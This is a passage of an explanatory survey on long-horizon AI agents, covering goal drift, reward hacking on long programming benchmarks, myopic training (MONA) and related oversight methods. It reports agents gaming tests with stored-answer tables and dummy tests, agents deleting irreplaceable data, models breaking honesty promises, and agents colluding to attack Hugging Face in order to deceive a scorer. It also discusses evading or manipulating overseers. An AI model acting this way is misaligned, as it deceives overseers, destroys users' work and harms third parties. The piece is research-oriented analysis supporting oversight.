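An agent can also lose track of what it is doing without making any one obvious mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with one developing understanding of the goal and the plan. The survey distinguishes task length from how much text a model can take in at once and from what the system remembers between sessions. A model that can take in a very long record may still act against something written at the beginning of it.

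In Vending-Bench, a simulation published in 2025, a language model runs a vending-machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to a summary of the results by Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model tested had runs that derailed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who created the simulation, found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so limited memory is unlikely to be the main cause.

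Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a shorter case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent kept its goal throughout but continued to act on a false assumption about what it had done, and nothing in its routine made it check.

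In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for *goal drift*, a shift in an agent's aim, by giving agents an explicit goal and then placing them in situations that encouraged a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree, although the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the record got longer. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent repeats a pattern of behaviour instead of an error. In both cases, a longer run can make the problem worse even if the agent plans no further ahead.

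### Incoherence or a wrong goal?

Writers who worry about power-seeking AI usually imagine a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that failures on long and difficult tasks will more often be inconsistent, like industrial accidents. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

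error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two programming agents each fail half of the tests run on their code. One always fails the same half, so its incoherence is 0. The other has an even chance of failing each test in each run, so its incoherence is 0.5. The second agent's incoherence is below 1 because it still fails half of the tests on average, which counts as bias.

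Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model on tasks including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same science question or programming problem. The longer attempts were about as successful but considerably more incoherent, so the difficulty of the task cannot be the whole explanation.

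The comparison does not establish that length causes incoherence, because a model that gets confused may take longer. When the researchers instead let models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

More capable models do not necessarily avoid this problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the results for the hardest questions were noisy. In a separate experiment, networks were trained to imitate the steps of a simple optimisation method. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, as if the networks learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably.

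One objection is that the measure usefully shows how repeatable a failure is, but not why it happens. For a single test that passes in a share q of runs, the error is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is q. A test that passes 95% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, even if the agent deliberately sabotaged the one run in twenty that failed. Conversely, a test that the model always fails because it lacks some skill counts as pure bias, although no wrong goal is involved.

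The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the goals set for the models in these tests were sound. They expect that if the training reward is flawed, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. Their argument therefore makes reward hacking more important. It is also consistent with the earlier worry about systems that behave well only until training ends, since ordinary tests would not reveal a harmful goal.

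Some of the most damaging actions fit neither description. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The deletion was an instrumental detour, and each step made sense locally. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. The benchmark counted the run with the lost experiment as solved, so a measure based on test results would record a success with no bias or variance.

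## 2025 and 2026: long tasks give agents more ways to exploit tests

Automated tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, which is how a run that destroyed weeks of results could count as a success. People who give agents long programming jobs rely on them because they cannot read everything the agents write. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need five hours for a 1,500-line program and about nine working weeks for a 110,000-line one.

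Research has the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on open questions in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for programming agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Every automatic check is a proxy for what the user wants, and training an agent to pass it widens the difference between the two.

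### Programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 30 programming tasks. In each, an agent writes a complete program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads a common data format to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, each of which checks a single feature. A second set, which the agent never sees, combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. The measure is

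gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues ran three programming agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, about 2,000 times. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. That trend adds about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

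Larger programs have more interactions between features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 40 features form 780, so testing each feature separately leaves a growing share of the program's behaviour unchecked. This gives agents more ways to exploit the tests, and it also means that more honest mistakes can go undetected.

### How much of the gap is exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. More often, agents built each feature in isolation. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that the joining code had added. An agent could produce this result by fixing one failing test at a time, without planning to deceive.

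Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. A lack of skill could explain this at least as well as a greater tendency to cheat. Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently do the work once the visible tests checked for it. But the gap grew by 25 points on a task to write a C compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks.

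Code size is also only a rough guide to the gap. In the fitted trend, it accounted for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

The larger gaps on long tasks may come partly from sparser testing and less time for each part of the program. Tasks below 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and those above 25,000 lines had 54, although the larger programs were about nine times as long, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. Most tasks also had the same limit of ten minutes per step, whatever their size.

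A much larger program shows that size alone does not produce a large gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, checking it against more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 points for agents working alone. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The test programs used during development were all valid, so none of them had prompted work on rejecting invalid ones. The supervision, tests and working time all differed from the main experiment, so the comparison cannot show which of them kept the gap small.

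### More attempts at the same task

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence about the effect of run length. Agents tried to speed up 43 small pieces of code for graphics processors. They could see how fast each piece ran by itself, while a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Neither harder tasks nor extra training can explain this increase, because the tasks stayed the same and the models did not change during the runs.

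The result still overstates deliberate exploitation, because the experiment also counted it as reward hacking when a piece of code became faster without measurably affecting the program around it.

A search program keeps whichever version scores best on the visible test, so more attempts give it more chances to keep one that scores well without being good. The planner that chose among 100 barely tested routes had the same problem.

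In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table, a mistake that required no long-range planning because the program only had to compare two scores.

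Asking the agent to look for signs of exploitation in its own work helped only sometimes. On the graphics tasks, two of the four versions of this self-review reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not reduce it. On a second set of tasks, one of the two versions that had worked on the graphics tasks increased the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### When exploits cost less than honest work

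The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each, which is long enough to make an elaborate exploit worthwhile. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, in another programming language. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in total. The agents had between two and ten hours, and every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

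Desai and colleagues then used a language model to help them examine every run for attempts to get round the tests. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted one. None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. The researchers had attacked their own tests before release and fixed the weaknesses they found, and the final scoring included checks for tampering. But their audit could detect only exploits that left traces, so the number of attempts may be higher, and a successful exploit could have gone unnoticed.

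Several exploit attempts took 30 to 40 or more steps. On the same tasks, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work. Task length may matter because an exploit can save a larger share of the work on a longer task. A 40-step exploit is less than 2% of the length of the median run in SWE-Marathon (2,347 steps), but more than 20% of the median in the older benchmark SWE-bench (187 steps).

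In the earlier example, disabling the sensor was worthwhile only at a high discount factor. A successful exploit in SWE-Marathon would earn its reward sooner than honest work, so it would be the better choice at any discount factor. This failure requires a long task, but it can occur in an agent with a short optimisation horizon.

Some agents turned to exploits only after working honestly for a long time. One worked on a C compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on the remaining language features and began to imitate the expected results of the visible tests. Another agent was still planning an exploit after 1,500 steps. On the Kubernetes task, however, an agent decided after about 25 steps that the job was infeasible because of its size, and tried to fill the test suite with thousands of dummy tests.

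Desai and colleagues found large differences between models on the same tasks. They did not vary task length, so they could not measure its effect. The table shows the results for the four models, with 200 runs each.

| Model | Runs with an attempted exploit | Runs with a submitted exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1 |

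In the SWE-Marathon audit, MiniMax M2.7 submitted no exploits in 100 runs, so a long task is not enough to make an agent cheat. The audit's exploit rates also do not follow the pattern in SpecBench, where weaker models had larger gaps. SpecBench mostly detects programs whose parts do not work together, while the audit checks for attempts to deceive the tests, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other.

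### Harder tasks, even when they are short

Long tasks also tend to be difficult, and difficulty alone can encourage cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) tested this with short games. The researchers planted a bug in the game's program and gave agents access to files that included the program and the solution. Software recorded whenever an agent opened the solution or used the bug.

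The researchers made each game harder in five stages. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they cut the guesses allowed from six to two. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, they increased the discs from three to seven. They also shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Five models played each version ten times, and for most models and games the cheating rate rose with difficulty.

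Wordle is the most useful of the three games for separating difficulty from length. Adding discs to Tower of Hanoi raises the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127, so the harder game is also longer. The harder version of Wordle is shorter, so a rise in cheating on it cannot come from a longer task. Some of the cheating on long programming tasks may therefore also be a response to their difficulty.

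In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied the agents' exposure to the game instead. Three models played ten Wordle games in a row, 20 times each, with a record of all the earlier games. Cheating often began only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. A one-game test would have missed much of this cheating. The longer run gave the models more chances to find the solution file, and the record of having used it may have made them more likely to use it again, much as earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes.

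Making the solution harder to find reduced the cheating rate, as one would expect if the effort an exploit takes affects whether agents use it. Forbidding exploits in the instructions also reduced the rate, but not to zero. Opening the solution counted as cheating even if the agent was only exploring, and the ordinary Wordle instructions did not forbid it. Exploration is a less likely explanation when the agent opens the file again in later games or writes in its reasoning that it is cheating.

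### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data to prove that it had broken into a program. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

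According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The test's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine.

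The attack was a long detour, useful only for gathering information for a later attempt to deceive the scorer. It was also unnecessary. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

Long runs made the attack easier. The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, then shared tools and divided up the work before breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Impossible tasks, which left the agents no honest way to succeed, also contributed, as did a shared software service that let them find each other. By cooperating, the agents also did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even in a long run. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so the incident cannot show how much the length of the runs mattered.

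Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but would give the others useful information. These risks are hard to explain as attempts to improve their own scores. Some of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had less to lose. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

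OpenAI reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before this test. METR's investigation did not cover those earlier incidents or how training had produced the behaviour. Training would have reinforced this cooperation if the agents that cooperated also scored better, but the investigation provides no evidence on whether this happened.

### More reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

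Developers lengthened agents' tasks in the same years that they greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The extra training could make models exploit tests more often even if the tasks stayed the same length. One way this could happen is *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents the process that scores its work and acts on what it predicts that process will reward. An agent can also exploit a test without reward-seeking, as the database with disconnected features shows.

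Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the scorer rewards what the developers want, because a model trying to satisfy either one behaves the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore studied cases where the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the scorer rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

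In the main test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Copy taught that the scorer rewards finishing | Copy taught that the scorer rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

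The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. So its honesty after learning that the scorer valued honesty is weak evidence that it was committed to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether later versions were simply more easily influenced by documents. They taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the scorer against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law more strongly than earlier versions did. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the conflict did not involve the scorer, such as when it was between users and leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

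Since the early and late versions faced the same tests, longer tests cannot explain the change. But the experiment does not show which aspect of the training caused it. The late version had more training, but the variety or length of the training tasks may also have mattered. The run also left out safety training, so the figures may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore why variety in training tasks might matter. A habit that suits only one kind of task earns reward only when that kind comes up, while working out what the scorer rewards can help with every kind. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. The variety needed and the initial chance of reward-seeking form a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that chance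 can be offset by multiplying the variety by a constant factor. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training favours such general strategies when the amount of computing stays the same. Both predictions come from simplified models and still need testing on real training runs.

Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning may both contribute. Training could explain why GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its SWE-Marathon runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%, although the two models differ in many other ways. But training cannot explain why the gap between visible and real improvements widened between step 10 and step 100 on the graphics tasks, because the models were no longer learning. The two causes are hard to separate because developers who add long tasks to a model's training usually also make that training more varied. A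 direct test would give early and late versions of one model both short and long tasks of equal difficulty, with the same number of tests per feature, and count deliberate exploits separately from honest mistakes.

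## Limiting the horizon as a means of oversight

Developers can respond to agents that exploit their tests by writing better tests, or by no longer rewarding an agent for what happens many steps after it acts. The second approach removes the incentive for long exploits. Jiang and colleagues favoured short horizons because their agents' world models were inaccurate. AI safety researchers favour them because people can judge a single step more reliably than a plan of a thousand steps.

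### Approval instead of outcomes

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed agents that take the actions a person would approve of, instead of the actions most likely to achieve a goal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents the idea through an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur works from predictions, Hugh rarely has to rate anything, so one person could oversee many agents.

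Such an agent may not choose the best action. In chess, Arthur picks the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano replies that the imagined Hugh can be far more capable than the real one. The imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, assistants and powerful computers, and he can rate small choices inside the program, such as which line of play to examine next.

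The ratings need careful design. Suppose Arthur can cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a longer road, and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh rates the better choice 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the road 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the road and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the road.

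Christiano argued that mistakes would do less damage under this scheme. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly too. It does not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals or try to hide the problem, as an agent with a badly specified goal might. Christiano was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour developing inside it, and thought this was probably the most important question to investigate.

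### How MONA works

A team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, published in January 2025. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, explain, the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, that leads to the largest total of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

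up to the end of the episode. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0. On most long tasks that alone would produce a useless agent, because the early steps earn nothing. MONA therefore adds a second reward for the same step and maximises

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first part, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing the action's results.

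During training, the agent attempts the whole task as usual. The training program then splits the record of that attempt into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and updates the network as if each step were a complete episode. As a result, reward received at step 20 can't reinforce what the agent did at step 3.

In the earlier example of an agent that could disable a sensor and be rewarded twice, a high discount factor made the exploit the better choice. MONA leaves the later rewards out of the calculation. Disabling the sensor brings no immediate reward, so its value depends on whether the overseer thinks it would help. An overseer who sees no point in it might score it 0 and score starting work 0.9, and the agent would learn to start work even if the overseer did not know that the exploit existed.

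Designers can also choose a setting between the two extremes, where the agent counts immediate rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of the position it has reached by then. Unlike a discount factor, this rule counts rewards within those M steps in full and gives no direct credit for anything after them.

### Which states the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase the reward the agent gets in training. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly affects. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that such a diagram allows an incentive to control a state if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that state to a reward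 that counts for the decision.

Write sᵢ for the state that action aᵢ affects first. With ordinary training, the reward at every later step j counts, and the diagram contains the chain

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Without MONA, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, only the two rewards for the current step count, so the agent has an incentive to control sᵢ and those two rewards, but no later state, because later states don't affect either reward.

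The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, since approval is one of the two rewards, but it cannot gain by preparing an exploit that brings rewards later. The theorem covers incentives that come from training, so it does not rule out aims that a network has acquired in some other way.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had two steps to solve a programming problem. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

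After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only whether 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged, and its program returned the list as given. Ordinary training passes the reward for the program back to the step in which the agent wrote the tests, so it reinforces tests that are easy to pass. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the visible reward but did better on the researchers' hidden tests. Both agents were trained with the same rewards and tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

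The second experiment also had two steps. An agent summarised a fictional loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, but had biased the data so that using nationality would raise its reward. A monitor checked the summaries. With ordinary training, nationality came to influence the decisions without the monitor detecting it. With MONA, nationality did not influence the decisions, and the agent did about as well as is possible without that information.

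The camera experiment allowed longer plans. The agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole on a 4×4 grid. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

The length of the optimisation horizon can determine whether an agent prefers an exploit to the honest route. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the honest route takes 8 steps and the exploit scores at steps 14 and 20. Without an overseer's approval to guide it, an agent that looks only five steps ahead counts only penalties and has no reason to approach the hole. With a 15-step horizon, the honest route is worth 0.92 and the exploit 0.85. With a 20-step horizon, the exploit is worth 1.80, more than the honest route.

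Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval was noisy or absent, agents with the shortest horizons often failed at the task, agents with longer horizons behaved as intended, and agents with still longer horizons blocked the camera. With accurate approval, even an agent that optimised a single step did the task properly. These results are the clearest evidence so far that lengthening the optimisation horizon can itself cause an exploit, because the grid, the reward and the learning method stayed the same.

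The safe range also depended on the length of the exploit. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents began blocking it only at longer horizons. A designer usually doesn't know how long the shortest exploit is, so can't use this result to choose a safe horizon. The approval in the experiment was also unusually good. The researchers computed it from a policy that already solved the task as intended, then added noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

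In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always returned to competing, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting exploit, the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent one.

### When approval depends on outcomes

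Because it is hard to predict whether a step will be useful, an overseer might reasonably want to try out the rest of the task before approving the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as that summary's approval. The exploit came back, even though training was still myopic. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later step, but it could learn to write summaries that steered the frozen model.

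"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" ranks types of approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive type, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a less restrictive type, used in the main experiments, the overseer asks whether the action looks useful given that the agent will continue. Delegating the prediction of reward, for instance to a betting market, is riskier because traders who noticed an exploit would predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it. If the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the agent accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

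In practice, overseers will often be learned models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such an overseer by replacing the computed approval in the camera game with two small classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the exploit, and the difference between the two estimates was used as the approval.

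| Training | Exploited the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with computed approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not independently repeat the training. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit the reward. The learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the exploit.

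### What short steps cost

MONA agents will usually earn less of the measured reward than agents with ordinary training, because MONA does not maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would be unlikely to have approved it. In Go the reward is exactly what the designers want, so a surprising plan that wins is a good plan. Where the reward is flawed, a surprising plan may have scored well only because of the flaw, and an overseer may be unable to tell whether it did.

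How much performance is lost by limiting the horizon depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. If approval equals the future reward that a human expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas imitation can at best match the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the reward as written. If that reward has a flaw that can be exploited, the approval in the first case would also favour exploiting it.

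The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect most exploits and correct the reward. They expect the method to become useful when agents' plans are too hard for people to evaluate. But they say it may already be needed for a safety property where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

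MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written a program that checked for each test input and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such exploits are usually easier to detect, as long as each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate. If a developer treats a whole program as one step, the 2,900-line table of stored answers described earlier becomes a single-step exploit. With smaller steps, the overseer has more of them to assess and still needs better ways to check each one.

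A shorter horizon does not always make an exploit less likely. A myopic agent can take the first step of a long exploit by accident if that step happens to look good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that counts one step earns 91 points, while one that counts two steps earns −91. Their general claim that longer horizons bring more reward and more risk therefore has exceptions.

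### How long-term incentives can return

Setting the discount factor to zero may not be enough to make training myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends partly on its previous choice.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
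|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. At γ = 0, only immediate reward counts, so the agent should learn to defect. With a basic training method, it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores, so the outer loop copied them. In large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, although each agent's own training still ignored the future.

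Q-learning also failed, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so its estimates mixed the effect of cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

A simulated news service showed how this could matter outside a game. The program was supposed to predict which articles users would click on. It could also become more accurate by changing what users liked or driving away users who were hard to predict. With the outer loop, its accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed more.

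Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from anything it sets up. This greatly reduced the problem in the small tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but did not work well in the news simulation. The news result is a warning for methods like MONA, because a company could add an outer loop unintentionally. For example, if it trained twenty agents myopically and released the one whose customers renewed their subscriptions most often, it would be selecting for long-term results that its training was designed to exclude.

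### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

Richard Ngo, whose objection Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that an agent with myopic training may still think far ahead. Suppose the overseer's approval for each action equals all the future reward it will lead to. The agent then scores best by working out the long-term consequences of its actions, just as an agent with ordinary training would. Ngo also pointed out that any approval function A(s, a) corresponds to a reward function

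R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state, s′)

Ordinary training on a reward R leads to the same best behaviour as myopic training on an approval score A, if R is the action's approval minus the discount factor γ times the approval of the best action in the next state. For example, if an action has an approval of 0.9, the best action in the next state has an approval of 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. On this argument, myopic training has no special tendency to produce short-sighted thinking.

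The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with the scoring. Ngo accepted this but doubted that an agent would find a way to tamper with its training by chance. In the camera experiment, interference benefits the agent, and the two kinds of training led to opposite behaviour. The risk of interference has also become harder to dismiss since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how their scorer worked.

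Ngo also worried that the overseer could be manipulated by the plans it evaluates. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, while an overseer judges each paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the planned book contains effective propaganda, an overseer who predicts it in enough detail may be persuaded by it and approve the opening. An overseer who cannot predict the book that well avoids this, but may be unable to train a good novelist. The problem is less serious if overseers can judge useful plans in less detail than it takes for a manipulative plan to persuade them. Ngo thought this unlikely in areas such as engineering, where success depends on details.

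Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour, and that a model may still pursue exploits because of a character it acquired elsewhere. But they showed that the method can undo a habit as well as prevent one. A small network that began by blocking the camera every time stopped under MONA and learned the intended task. A test on a grid cannot show whether myopic training would also remove a long-term aim from a large language model.

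### Comparing only runs of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown without changing their planning horizon. Designers would train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of equal length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. The agent would prefer a five-hour run with more work done to a five-hour run with less, but it would have no preference between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run.

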